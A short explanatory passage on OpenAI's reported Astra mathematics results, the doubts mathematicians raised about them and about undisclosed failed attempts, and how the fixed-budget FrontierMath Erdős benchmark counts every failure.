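Astra's most impressive results came from outside this test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes new results by an early version of Astra on ten problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Bloom called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though in 2025 he had called an OpenAI executive's announcement about Erdős problems "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found existing solutions. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed by early August 2026, and mathematicians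 still had to check that each formal statement matched the original problem and judge whether the result mattered.

OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how many it tried or what the failures cost. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest that Astra can solve many such problems, while ten in 2,000 would suggest that it rarely succeeds and that OpenAI could afford to keep trying.

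*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this uncertainty by fixing the problems and the budget in advance and counting every failure. A higher-scoring system has used the same money better, though possibly by making many quick tries within its $300. Only two problems were solved in the first test, so the scores can't yet show how quickly success rises with ability.
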